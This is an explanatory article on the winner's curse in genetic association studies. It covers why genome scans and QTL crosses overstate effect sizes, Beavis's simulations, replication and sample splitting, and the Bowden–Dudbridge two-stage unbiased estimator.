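# Winner's curse corrections for effect sizes in genetic association studies

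## Why the strongest results of a genome scan are overstated

In genetics, the winner's curse is the tendency of a genome scan to overestimate the effects it picks out. When researchers measure the same effects again in new subjects, most come out smaller and some vanish. Plant and animal geneticists call this the Beavis effect, after William Beavis's simulations of experimental crosses. It happens even when each measurement is sound and right on average, because luck is part of what made the strongest results the strongest.

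### What a scan measures

Geneticists compare people at markers, the positions in the genome where people differ. The usual marker is a single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a difference of one DNA letter, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) reads hundreds of thousands or millions of markers in each of thousands of people, then tests the markers one at a time for association with a trait. For a trait such as height the test is a straight-line fit, of the kind that *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* sets out:

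y = βx + e

Here y is a person's trait, x is the number of copies of the variant the person carries (often rescaled), and e is everything else that affects the trait. The slope β is the effect size, the change in the trait associated with one more copy. For a disease, β is the change in the log odds of the disease, though papers often report the odds ratio instead, where 1 means no effect.

The naive estimate is the scan's estimate of β, reported without adjusting for how researchers chose the marker. Its standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if they repeated the study many times with new people. The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error. For example, an estimate of 0.3 cm of height per copy with a standard error of 0.05 cm has a z-score of 6.

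Researchers in most sciences require a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a marker with no effect would produce a result this extreme less than one time in twenty. In a scan of a million markers, that threshold would let through about 50,000 markers with no effect. GWAS researchers therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million and corresponds to a z-score above 5.45 or below −5.45. Dividing by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) limits the chance of one or more false positives in the whole scan to about 5%.

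The million in that division is an estimate of how many independent tests the genome contains, regardless of how many markers a study reads. The two numbers differ because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), the correlation between nearby markers. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a person's variant at one marker often predicts the variant at the next. LD is usually measured by r², which runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as strong association, according to *Sample Size Calculation in Genetic Association Studies*. The International HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common human variation, estimated that there are 150 independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA in people of European descent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* scales this up to 900,000 to 1,000,000 tests for the whole genome. In *Estimation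 of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used permutation on real British genotypes and extrapolated to an infinitely dense set of markers. Their threshold was 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, close enough to the conventional one that the difference hardly matters here.

Because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), a marker can pass the threshold without having any effect itself, if it is correlated with a variant that does. One real signal usually produces associations at many neighbouring markers, and their estimates share the same chance error as well as the same cause. Fifty markers with similarly large estimated effects may therefore reflect a single overestimate.

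### The average of what gets through

Write μ for the true effect divided by the standard error, and Z for the z-score that the scan produces. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, start from the standard assumption that

Z ~ N(μ, 1)

The observed z-score follows a bell curve centred on the true value μ, with variance 1. A marker with μ = 4 scores between about 2 and 6 in 95% of scans and averages 4, so the z-score is unbiased at this stage. μ depends on the study as well as the biology, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Quadrupling the sample size therefore doubles μ for the same marker.

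Now suppose the researchers report the marker only if Z exceeds a cut-off c. The probability that it does is the study's power for this marker, 1 − Φ(c − μ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw (mean 0, variance 1) falls below x. To find the average score when the marker passes, we can write Z as the true value μ plus noise ε. The marker passes exactly when ε exceeds c − μ, so the average reported score is μ plus the average of the noise draws that exceed c − μ.

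That second average is a short piece of calculus. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x. Weight each value of the noise by φ, integrate from c − μ upwards, and divide by the probability of landing in that region. Because the slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), the integral comes to φ(c − μ) and nothing else. Hence

E[Z | Z > c] = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

The left side is the expected z-score given that it passed the cut-off. The fraction on the right is the bias in standard errors, which is always positive. Multiplying it by the standard error converts it to centimetres or log odds. For negative scores, the bias has the same size but the opposite sign. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, derive the two-sided version, which has extra terms for a marker that passes in the wrong direction. Those terms are negligible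 at the genome-wide threshold for the values of μ used below.

With c = 5.45 the formula gives these values:

| True μ | Power | Average reported z | Inflation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 5.70 | 185% | 13.8 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.90 | 47% | 3.7 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 94% | 7.13 | 2% | 0.8 |

The true effect nearly triples from the first row to the third, but the average reported score rises by only about a tenth. A reader who sees a z-score of 5.8 therefore learns that the marker passed the significance threshold, but little about how large its true effect is.

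Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Without selection, the MSE of a z-score is 1. At μ = 4, selection raises it to 3.7, nearly all of it from bias. At μ = 7, it falls slightly below 1 because the cut-off removes z-scores far below μ. A correction that greatly reduces every reported effect would therefore help in the second row but could increase the error in the fourth. Forde and colleagues judge corrections mainly by MSE or its square root because removing bias usually adds variance, so a nearly unbiased method can still give estimates far from the truth.

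### Why power decides how bad it is

The table shows inflation falling as power rises. Van Zwet and Cator proved that this always holds under the normal model. The relative bias depends only on μ and c, and it falls as μ grows and rises as c grows. A strict cut-off therefore keeps false markers off the list but exaggerates many of the true ones on it. At the usual cut-off of 1.96, a marker with μ = 4 has an average reported score of 4.05, about 1% too high. With a cut-off of 5.45, the same marker in the same people has an average reported score that is 47% too high.

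A larger sample reduces the inflation, where a study can get one. Quadrupling the sample raises μ from 4 to 8 for the same marker, which then passes the significance threshold more than 99% of the time, with inflation of about 0.2%.

Low-power markers appear in published lists because there are so many of them, even though each has little chance of passing. Under the distribution of effects assumed in *Polygenic power calculator*, most markers that truly affect a trait have power close to zero or close to one. If a trait has 10 markers at μ = 7 and 10,000 independent ones at μ = 2, about nine of the first group and three of the second will pass. Those three will have z-scores around 5.7, nearly three times μ, and none of them can be identified as inflated from its own result alone.

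In simulations of a million markers, Forde and colleagues counted a significant marker as badly overestimated if its estimated effect exceeded the true effect by more than 1.96 standard errors. The share of such markers fell when they raised the sample from 30,000 to 300,000 people and when they made the trait more heritable. It rose when they spread the same heritability over ten times as many markers, which makes each effect smaller. All three changes work through power, and they point out that different combinations of sample size and genetics can produce the same distribution of power.

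Real data show a similar gradient. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* reports 100 random splits of data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, into three equal parts. In each split, one part served as the discovery scan for body mass index. Some markers had associations up to five times greater in the splits where they passed the genome-wide threshold than on average over all the splits. For markers whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower, the excess was under 25%. A fivefold excess at the threshold corresponds to a true z-score of little more than 1.

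The reported size of an effect is a poor guide to which kind of marker it belongs to. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009) lists ten markers that researchers carried forward from a scan of type 1 diabetes to a follow-up with 4,000 cases and 5,000 controls. All ten odds ratios were lower in the follow-up. Two of the markers had the same odds ratio in the scan, 1.33, but in the follow-up one had an odds ratio of 1.29 and the other 1.00, which means no effect. The marker that kept most of its effect had the narrower confidence interval in the scan, and so the larger z-score (roughly 5.3 against 4.2, calculated from the intervals). One pair is little evidence, but the result is consistent with the formula.

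The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the naive estimate, does not account for this selection either. For a marker with μ = 4 that has passed the genome-wide threshold, the interval contains the true value about 66% of the time. If μ is below 3.49, the interval never contains it, because even a score right at the threshold of 5.45 puts the lower end at 3.49.

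### Threshold bias and ranking bias

The inflation discussed so far is threshold bias, which arises because researchers report only estimates above a cut-off. It would affect a study of a single marker, chosen in advance, if the result were published only when significant. A genome scan also has ranking bias. Researchers rank the markers and look at the top of the list, and an estimate that ranks first out of many is probably too high even if nobody applied a cut-off.

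If 1,000 independent markers have no effect, their z-scores are standard normal draws. The average of these scores is close to 0, but the largest is about 3.2 on average. The naive estimate for the top marker would therefore typically be more than three standard errors above its true effect of zero. Selecting the largest score causes this bias even without a significance threshold, and almost certainly none of the 1,000 markers would pass a threshold of 5.45.

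Write M_N for the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It climbs quickly at first and then slowly:

- M₁₀ is about 1.5
- M₁₀₀ is about 2.5
- M₁₀₀₀ is about 3.2
- for a million draws it is about 4.9, which shows why a genome-wide cut-off has to sit above 5.

Ranking bias is worst when all N markers share the same true μ, in which case the winner's score averages μ + M_N. Real markers differ in their true effects, and a marker with a much larger effect than the rest would have ranked first with almost any noise, so its rank is little evidence that noise raised its score. A marker with μ = 10 among 999 markers of no effect has practically no ranking bias. The bias is larger where many markers have similar true effects, because chance then determines their order. Bowden and Dudbridge note that it also affects the second and third most significant markers. LD reduces the bias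 somewhat, since a million correlated markers offer fewer separate chances of a large upward error than a million independent ones.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions for things of uncertain value, such as offshore oil, where the bidder with the highest guess wins and so tends to overpay.

Authors disagree on what "winner's curse" covers. Bowden and Dudbridge write of "significance bias" and Forde and colleagues of "selection bias", but both mean threshold bias. *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability* defines the winner's curse in terms of thresholds. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, instead call selection by a cut-off the "file drawer problem" and reserve "winner's curse" for choosing the smallest of many p-values. Here the term means the total upward bias from threshold and ranking together.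 The distinction matters in practice because a method designed to correct one source of bias can leave the other in place.

The bias cannot simply be subtracted, because it depends on μ, which is unknown. Bowden and Dudbridge cite proofs that no unbiased estimate of the top-ranking effect exists when the scan is the only data. Statistical geneticists have responded in four ways. Some hold that only subjects who played no part in the discovery can give an unbiased estimate of the effect. Others use the formula above in reverse to find the true effect that best fits a score known to have passed the threshold. A third group repeats the whole selection on resampled versions of the data to see how much the selected estimates fall. A fourth group holds that every estimate in the scan, significant or not, should move towards zero by an amount calculated from the whole scan.

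## The Beavis effect in experimental crosses

Plant and animal geneticists encountered the winner's curse in experiments much smaller than a GWAS. They searched the offspring of planned crosses for quantitative trait loci (QTL), stretches of the genome that affect a measurable trait such as yield or body weight. In a review of the methods, Broman explains that agricultural researchers use the results to design better crosses, while biomedical researchers hope to find drug targets. The size of a QTL's effect matters for both purposes, and a breeder has little use for a QTL with a tiny effect, even if it is real.

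### Mapping a trait in a cross

A cross starts with two inbred lines, in which every individual carries two identical copies of each chromosome. Their first-generation offspring are genetically identical, with one copy of each chromosome from each line. Breeders mate these offspring with each other to produce a second generation, the F2. At any marker where the two lines differ, about a quarter of the F2 carry two copies of the first line's variant, a quarter two copies of the second line's, and the rest one of each.

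The simplest test compares the average trait in these groups. As in a GWAS, the marker only has to be near a gene that affects the trait. Suppose the two extreme genotypes at a QTL differ by 2a, and c is the chance that recombination (the exchange of DNA between a parent's two chromosome copies) separates the QTL from the marker. According to the textbook chapter *Linkage Mapping And Characterizing QTLs* (2022), the two extreme marker groups then differ by 2a(1 − 2c) on average. With c = 0.1, this is 80% of the true difference. A small difference can therefore come from a weak QTL beside the marker or a stronger one further away, and geneticists use pairs of neighbouring markers to distinguish the two.

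Researchers usually report the size of a QTL as the share of the trait's variance it explains. In an F2 where each copy of a variant adds the same amount, a, to the trait, the QTL contributes a variance of a²/2. If plant height has a standard deviation of 10 cm and each copy adds 2 cm, the QTL contributes a variance of 2 cm² out of a total of 100 cm², or 2%.

The evidence for a QTL is its LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the data are with a QTL at that position than without one. King and Long (2017), in *The Beavis Effect in Next-Generation Mapping Panels in Drosophila melanogaster*, convert this score into a share of variance for n individuals or lines:

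share = 1 − 10^(−2 × LOD / n)

Under this conversion, a LOD threshold implies a minimum share of variance that a study can report for a QTL. At a threshold of 3, the minimum is about 13% with 100 progeny, 7% with 200 and 1.4% with 1,000. A QTL that explains 1% of the variance can reach that threshold in a study of 100 progeny only if chance inflates its estimate about thirteenfold or more.

### Beavis's simulations

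In 1994 and 1998, William Beavis published simulations of crosses in which he knew the true QTLs. *Unveiling the Mysteries of Non-Mendelian Heredity in Plant Breeding* repeats the usual summary that estimates of variance explained were too high with 100 progeny, less so with 500, and close to the true values with 1,000.

That summary understates the bias in larger crosses when the QTL is small. *Linkage Mapping And Characterizing QTLs* gives Beavis's figures for a QTL that explained 0.75% of the variance. With 100 F2 progeny, he detected it 3% of the time, and the estimates from those detections averaged 15.8%, about 21 times the true value. With 1,000 progeny, he detected it 25% of the time, and the estimates averaged about 1.5%, twice the true value. Both averages are just above the smallest estimates that could reach a LOD score of 3 at those sample sizes.

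In another simulation, Beavis gave the trait 40 QTLs, each explaining 1.6% of the variance. With 100 progeny, he detected only 4% of them, or one or two per experiment, and their estimated shares of the variance averaged 16.3%. The estimates were also skewed, with a few very large ones and many more moderate ones. Although all 40 QTLs had equal effects, a geneticist would naturally conclude from these results that one or two major genes and some lesser ones control the trait.

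Low power also explains why crosses can disagree. If a second team repeats the experiment with 100 new plants, it has a 4% chance of detecting any particular QTL that the first team reported. The two teams will usually publish different lists even though the same 40 QTLs affect the trait in both crosses. King and Long note that researchers have called such results contradictory, or proposed complex biological explanations for them, when the Beavis effect could account for the difference.

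Breeders were slow to recognize the Beavis effect. Almost two decades after Beavis's first paper, Raghavan and Collard (2012) reported in *Effect of small mapping population sizes on reliability of quantitative trait locus* that mapping populations typically had 100 to 200 individuals. They suspect that laboratory and field researchers found the simulations and mathematics hard to follow, and that few saw the work because it was published mainly in conference proceedings and book chapters.

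They simulated populations of 1,000 inbred lines and drew repeated samples of 94 and 190 lines from each. One QTL explained 24% of the variance in a full population. In ten samples of 94 lines, its estimated share ranged from 15% to 34%, and in two of the samples the trait's three QTLs together appeared to explain 101% of the variance. But the QTL's average estimate over the ten samples was 25%, close to the true value. It was large enough to be detected in every sample, so selection did not bias the average. Small samples make the estimates of large QTLs vary in both directions, but estimates are systematically inflated when a QTL is often missed.

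### Why the variance is inflated more than the effect

Xu (2003), in *Theoretical basis of the Beavis effect*, attributed the inflation to threshold bias, meaning that the reported effects come from a distribution truncated at the critical value. The formula in the previous section therefore applies to them. King and Long report that Xu's predictions for a backcross, in which breeders mate the first generation back to one parental line, agreed with Beavis's simulations.

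The bias in the estimated effect is 0.80 standard errors when power is 50%, 1.75 at 10% and 2.67 at 1%. These biases can be large relative to the true effect, because in a small cross the standard error can exceed the effect. In Beavis's case of a QTL that explains 0.75% of the variance, with 100 progeny, the true effect is only about 0.87 standard errors.

Squaring makes matters worse. The variance a QTL explains depends on the square of its effect, so an effect that is three times too large gives a variance nine times too large. There is also a second bias, which Wang, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Estimating genetic variance contributed by a quantitative trait locus*, separate from the Beavis effect because it needs no significance test. Write the estimated effect as the true effect α plus an error e. Its square is

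α² + 2αe + e²

The error averages zero, so the middle term does too. The last term is the squared error, which is never negative and averages s², the squared standard error. The squared estimate is therefore too high by s² on average, even if researchers report every QTL they test.

In a cross, this adds roughly 1/n to the estimated share of variance for each effect in the model. With 100 progeny, that is about one percentage point, so a QTL that explains 0.75% of the variance would average about 1.75% across all experiments, including those where it was not significant. With 1,000 progeny, it adds about 0.1 percentage points.

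Selection and squaring can go into one formula. Let μ again be the true effect in standard errors, c the cut-off, and λ the average noise among estimates that pass, which is the bias term from the previous section. Then

E[Z² | Z > c] = μ² + 1 + (c + μ)λ

The 1 comes from squaring and the last term from selection. For the 0.75% QTL with 100 progeny and a cut-off of 3.7 standard errors (roughly a LOD score of 3), λ is about 3.1. The three terms are 0.8, 1 and 14.3, which add up to about 16, so nearly all of the inflation here comes from selection. The reported effect averages 4.0 standard errors, which is 4.6 times the true effect, and its square averages 21 times the true value. Beavis's simulated ratio was also 21, but the close match is partly luck, because this calculation covers a single marker and his scans searched many positions.

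### Fruit flies and mice

Geneticists have since replaced many two-line crosses with larger and more diverse panels. To find out whether the Beavis effect was as strong in these panels, King and Long compared two collections of inbred fruit flies. The *Drosophila* Genetic Reference Panel (DGRP) descends from wild-caught females, and researchers test its lines one SNP at a time, as in a human GWAS. Breeders made the *Drosophila* Synthetic Population Resource (DSPR) by intercrossing eight founder lines for 50 generations and then inbreeding the descendants. Researchers test the DSPR lines for associations between a trait and the founder each stretch of DNA came from.

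King and Long used the flies' real genotypes and simulated the trait. In each run, they placed one QTL at a random position and set it to explain 5%, 10% or 20% of the variance. They scanned 2,000 random traits with no QTL to find the significance threshold that gave a scan a 5% chance of any false positive. They then repeated the simulation for the QTLs they had detected, to see how often a second study of the same panel would find them again.

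For a QTL that truly explains 5% of the variance, the average inflation was about sixfold with 100 lines and threefold with 200. The table lists these figures alongside the power and repeat rates for single-SNP QTLs in the DSPR, the only one of the two panels with more than 185 usable lines.

| Lines simulated | Average inflation | Power | Found again in a second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 times | 1.3% | 16% |
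| 185 | 3 times | 6.9% | 17% |
| 500 | 1.5 times | 48% | 90% |
| 878 | 1.1 times | 93% | 99% |

The repeat rates exceed the power because the second study searched only the region around the first result, which allows a lower threshold. King and Long add that the QTLs they detected first were easier to detect for other reasons, such as having a more evenly balanced variant. The repeat rates in the first two rows are rough because they are based on only 25 and 69 QTLs.

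At the same sample size, the DGRP had less power than the DSPR. With 185 lines, King and Long detected a QTL explaining 5% of the variance only 1.6% of the time, because a scan of 2.4 million SNPs needs a stricter p-value than one of about 11,000 positions. The inflation was similar in the two panels because the smallest share of variance that could reach significance was similar. The bias was slightly larger in the DSPR. King and Long suspect overfitting, which is consistent with the bias from squaring, because the founder model fits seven effects at each position. With 100 lines, seven effects would explain about 7% of the variance by chance alone.

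Replicating a QTL in the other panel is harder still, because only 34% of the SNPs that King and Long considered vary in both. Of 49 QTLs detected at 5% in the DGRP, 27 existed in the DSPR. A study of 185 DSPR lines found 6 of those 27 again, and a study of 878 lines found 17. King and Long conclude that a repeat is usually more likely to fail than to succeed, and that geneticists should not treat a failure as evidence that a QTL depends on the genes around it.

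Keele, Crouse and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of QTL Mapping Power in the Realized Collaborative Cross*, found the same pattern in mice. The Collaborative Cross is a panel of inbred strains descended from eight founders. Its planners proposed 1,000 strains, but genetic incompatibilities and the cost of upkeep left between 50 and 70. Keele and colleagues simulated traits on the genomes of 72 strains, some of which have since died out. For a QTL that truly explained 20% of the variance, the average estimate was about 60% with 40 strains and about 40% with all 72.

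A QTL that explains 20% of the variance is very large by the standards of human genetics, but the mouse panels have few strains. The number of lines multiplied by the QTL's true share of variance is roughly μ², the squared effect in standard errors, and the fly and mouse results agree on that scale. The product is about 9 for a 5% QTL in 185 fly lines and 8 for a 20% QTL in 40 mouse strains, and inflation is threefold in both. With 72 mouse strains the product is 14 and inflation is twofold. With 500 fly lines it is 25, and inflation falls to 1.5-fold. A panel of 1,000 lines therefore does not prevent large inflation if most QTLs explain well under 1% of the variance, as King and Long warn.

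With inbred strains, researchers can raise μ without adding strains by averaging measurements from several genetically identical animals. Keele and colleagues calculate that measuring an average of 1.8 mice from each of 40 strains would raise the share of variance explained by a QTL from 20% to an effective 31% and cut the inflation from threefold to about twofold. That assumes no other genes affect the trait. Averaging reduces environmental noise but leaves the differences that other genes cause between strains. If those differences made up 40% of the variance, the same extra mice would raise the QTL's share only to about 24%.

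### Corrections for crosses

Wang and colleagues correct for squaring by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared estimate, which needs only numbers that a scan already produces. Alternatively, they treat the QTL effect as a random draw and estimate its variance directly. They prove that the two methods are identical and amount to replacing the usual R² of a regression with the adjusted R². But neither method allows for selection. A QTL with a LOD score of 3 has a squared z-score of about 14, so subtracting 1 lowers its estimated variance by only 7%. An estimate of 16% would become 15%, when the true value might be 1%.

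Statistical geneticists proposed a method-of-moments correction for selection in genome scans in 2002. It finds the true effect whose average reported value, among results that pass the threshold, equals the observed value. Xu's laboratory extended this in 2021 to mixed models, which account for relatedness between the plants or animals by including a term for the combined effect of all the other genes. In these models, the squared z-score follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of the square of a normal variable with a nonzero mean μ. The researchers truncate this distribution at the significance threshold, then solve for the μ² that makes its average equal the observed statistic.

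They tried the method on grain width in 524 rice varieties, using more than 300,000 SNPs. The scan had found two QTLs. The larger had an estimated 12% share of the variation in grain width, and its test statistic was so extreme that the correction left the estimate unchanged. The correction lowered the estimate for the smaller QTL from 9% to 6%. In 2024 researchers published formulas for QTLs with more than one effect, such as those where one copy of a variant does not have exactly half the effect of two.

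The calculation requires the exact threshold, the standard error and a test statistic that follows the assumed distribution. It also treats the QTL's position as chosen in advance, although researchers usually report the highest peak in a region. Some results also have no sensible solution. With a z-score cut-off of 3.7, markers with no effect have an average squared z-score of about 15.6 when they pass. A QTL that only just passes has a squared z-score of 13.7, which is below that average, so the method's best estimate of its effect is zero.

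Researchers can instead simulate their own experiment. *Genetic dissection of assortative mating behavior* describes a cross between two species with 139 offspring, in which three QTLs each appeared to explain 23% to 31% of the difference in male behaviour between the species. The researchers simulated QTLs of many sizes to see which true sizes could have produced such estimates. They concluded that the estimates were not greatly inflated, and gave cautious lower limits of 10% and 20% for two of the three QTLs. This conclusion depends heavily on the mix of sizes in the simulation. King and Long point out that geneticists usually assume many small QTLs and very few large ones, and the more small ones there are, the more likely a large estimate is to have come from one of them.

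King and Long advise detecting QTLs in one part of the data and estimating their effect sizes in the rest. They acknowledge that researchers rarely do this, because holding back data lowers detection power. Failing that, they ask researchers to state the smallest share of variance they could have detected with their sample.

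## First view: measure the effect again in new subjects

People who hold the first view accept that a genome scan can find a gene without being able to measure its effect, so they measure the effect in subjects who were not in the scan. In *Large Upward Bias in Estimation of Locus-Specific Effects from Genomewide Scans*, Göring, Terwilliger and Blangero (2001) argued that in human genetics, no single data set of a size then realistic could reliably be used both to find a gene and to measure its effect. According to *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation*, they concluded that reliable estimates can come only from an independent sample.

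### Why one data set struggles to do both jobs

Göring and colleagues studied linkage scans, an older method in which researchers look for stretches of DNA that relatives share more often when their trait values are similar. They found that the estimated effect at a significant peak barely depended on the gene's true effect, unless that effect was large.

The same is true of a GWAS, because low-power markers that pass the threshold mostly have z-scores not far above 5.45. Their reported effects therefore depend mainly on the standard error, which depends on the number of subjects and how common the variant is.

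For example, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium published scans of seven diseases in 2007, with about 2,000 patients per disease and a shared group of 3,000 controls. For a common marker in these scans, the standard error of the log odds ratio was about 0.039, so the smallest estimated odds ratio that could pass the genome-wide threshold was 1.24. A marker with a true odds ratio of 1.08 would have an average reported value of 1.25 when it passed, and one with a true odds ratio of 1.17 would average 1.26. Because these averages are so close, a researcher could roughly predict the reported value for such markers before collecting any data.

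Smaller scans inflate effect sizes more. In simulated scans of 30,000 markers with 500 cases and 500 controls, a true odds ratio of 2 was estimated at closer to 5. Markers with no effect had similar estimates to markers with real effects, so the size of an estimate did not help to tell them apart.

Scans now include hundreds of thousands of people, so for the largest effects, the same data set can be used both to find markers and to estimate their effects. But in a larger scan, markers with weaker effects also reach the significance threshold, and their estimates are as uninformative as those of stronger markers in a smaller scan.

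Finding a variant and measuring its effect also require different subjects. Geneticists find genes more easily in families with several affected members, because risk variants are more common there. To measure how much a variant raises risk in the general population, they need a random sample of that population. This is a separate problem from the winner's curse, but another reason to measure the effect in different people.

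### Why new subjects remove the bias

Let X be a marker's estimate from the scan and Y its estimate from new subjects. Researchers choose the marker by looking at X. The chance error in Y is independent of X, so it still averages zero among the markers they choose:

E[Y | marker selected] = E[Y] = β

*Low-Complexity Methods for Estimation After Parameter Selection* (2019) proves that Y, the estimate from the new subjects, is unbiased under any selection rule that uses only the first sample. This is useful because researchers often choose markers partly by judgement, for instance by preferring those near a gene with a plausible function, and nobody could write that rule down as a formula.

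The new subjects must come from a population in which the marker has the same effect, and researchers must report Y however it turns out. If they report only replications with p below 0.05, they select a second time. For a marker whose true effect is 2 standard errors in the replication, the reported estimates would then average 2.77 standard errors, which is 39% too high. Bowden and Dudbridge observe that researchers usually report failed replications of a genome scan. Bowden and Dudbridge exclude designs in which a marker must also pass a second test, because selection then affects both stages.

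### What it costs to split one sample

Researchers without new subjects can search for markers in half of their sample and measure the effects in the other half. The measurement is unbiased, but the search loses power because halving the sample divides μ (the true effect in standard errors) by √2. A marker with μ = 5.45 in the full sample has μ = 3.85 in a random half, and the power to detect it falls from 50% to 5.5%.

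The last two columns of the table below give the mean squared error of the estimate when the marker has passed selection, scaled so that an unselected estimate from the full sample has an error of 1.

| μ in full sample | Power, full sample | Power, half | Error of naive estimate, full sample | Error of estimate from held-back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0.4% | 3.7 | 2 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 5.5% | 1.0 | 2 |
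| 7 | 94% | 31% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 1.0 | 2 |

At μ = 4, the held-back half gives a better estimate than the full sample, but splitting the sample makes researchers about one-seventeenth as likely to find the marker. At μ = 5.45, they are one-ninth as likely to find it, and the unbiased estimate from the held-back half has twice the average squared error of the biased estimate from the full sample. Splitting preserves most of the power only at μ = 10, where the naive estimate hardly needs correcting.

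An uneven split reduces either the loss of power or the loss of precision, but increases the other. If researchers search in 80% of the sample, they have 28% power to detect a marker with μ = 5.45, but the estimate from the remaining 20% has five times the variance of one from the full sample.

### Why no formula can make the scan's own estimate unbiased

Splitting is needed because a formula cannot always convert a selected result into an unbiased one. Putter and Rubinstein showed in 1968 that no unbiased estimate of the selected mean exists for normal data from a single stage. *On Estimating the Selected Treatment Mean under a Two-Stage Adaptive Design* (2023) notes that the same is true of binomial data, such as the number of patients who recover under the better of two treatments.

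The reason is easiest to see with a simple cut-off c, where the bias is φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ)), as before. The denominator is the probability of passing the cut-off. Multiplying the bias by this probability gives φ(c − μ), the average excess over all repetitions of the scan when failures count as zero.

Suppose researchers subtract a correction h(z) from every passing score z. For the result to be unbiased whatever μ is, the corrections must add up to the same amount:

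∫ h(z) φ(z − μ) dz = φ(c − μ) for every μ, integrating over z from c upwards

The right side is the height of the bell curve at z = c. To match it for every μ, h would have to be zero for every score above the cut-off and infinitely large at the cut-off itself, which no ordinary function can be. The same problem arises for the top-ranked marker, with the runner-up's score in place of c.

The theorem rules out only exact unbiasedness, and a formula can still remove much of the bias.

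### How Bowden and Dudbridge combine the two stages

Once a replication exists, the theorem no longer applies, because the replication estimate is itself unbiased. But using it alone wastes the scan, which may be much larger. The usual alternative is to pool the stages in a weighted average, with the more precise estimate counting for more:

m = (s₂²X + s₁²Y) / (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the scan and the replication. This average is biased because X is biased. Bowden and Dudbridge wanted an unbiased estimate that used both stages, so they adapted a method from clinical trials in which a company tests several treatments and takes the best into a second stage.

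Their method starts from Y and uses the Rao–Blackwell theorem to improve it. Suppose both standard errors are 1, and the top marker scored 6 in the scan and 2 in the replication. The average is 4, as it would be for scores of 5 and 3, or 4 and 4. The average contains all the information in the two scores about the true effect, and how a given average splits into two scores is due to chance.

Selection rules out some of these pairs. If the runner-up scored 5 in the scan, the top marker must have scored above 5 to rank first. The method averages the replication scores of the remaining pairs, all of which average 4, weighting each pair by its probability. The result is 2.7, between the replication score of 2 and the pooled average of 4.

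How far to trust the scan therefore depends on the runner-up. If the runner-up is at 3, the top marker would probably have ranked first anyway, and the estimate is 3.9. But if the runner-up is at 5.9, the top marker only just ranked first, and the estimate falls to 1.9, slightly below the replication result.

A marker in the middle of the list also has a marker above it, which limits how high its scan score could have been. In general the estimate is

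m − k × [φ(l) − φ(u)] / [Φ(u) − Φ(l)]

where k = s₂² / √(s₁² + s₂²). The values l and u are the lowest and highest scan estimates consistent with the marker's rank, expressed as distances from m in units of s₁² / √(s₁² + s₂²). Because researchers rank markers by significance, the limits come from the neighbours' z-scores multiplied by s₁. The top marker has no upper limit. For the lowest marker taken forward, the p-value threshold supplies the lower limit. Bowden and Dudbridge's full version adds terms for effects in the opposite direction, which are negligible for strong signals.

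By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, averaging in this way keeps the estimate unbiased without increasing its variance. The normal distribution also has a property called completeness, so no other estimate that is unbiased given the ranking has a smaller variance. As the replication becomes very small, the correction turns back into the impossible spike, and the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

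The calculation needs only the summary results of the two studies. MRC IEU, a genetic epidemiology unit at the University of Bristol, includes it in a software package for winner's curse corrections and demonstrates it on simulated data. The top marker had an estimated effect of 0.048 in the scan and 0.036 in the replication. The top two markers both had z-scores of 7.26 to two decimals, and the combined estimate for the top marker was 0.034, lower than the estimate from either study.

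Bowden and Dudbridge assume that the markers are independent, but markers in linkage disequilibrium (LD) are correlated. They expected this to do little harm because ranking bias is smaller among correlated markers. Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation in the analysis of two-stage genome-wide association*, extended the estimator to markers with any known pattern of correlation. For clinical trials, *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs* (2026) gives a version of the estimator that works for any selection rule, as long as the rule and the other results together imply limits on the first-stage estimate.

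### The Wellcome Trust markers

Bowden and Dudbridge tried their estimator on two of the Wellcome Trust scans. Of the ten type 1 diabetes markers mentioned earlier, seven reached p below 0.05 in the replication. For Crohn's disease, researchers had followed up eleven markers in a smaller group of 1,182 cases and 2,024 controls. These are the odds ratios for five of the markers:

| Marker | Disease | Scan | Replication | Pooled average | Combined estimate |
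|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs17388568 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| rs12061474 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| rs17234657 | Crohn's disease | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| rs9292777 | Crohn's disease | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| rs10801047 | Crohn's disease | 1.38 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

On the log odds scale, the estimated effect of rs17388568 was about two-thirds smaller in the replication. The pooled average brought back some of the inflation, but the combined estimate did not. The marker whose effect disappeared entirely, rs12061474, was the least significant of the ten in the scan.

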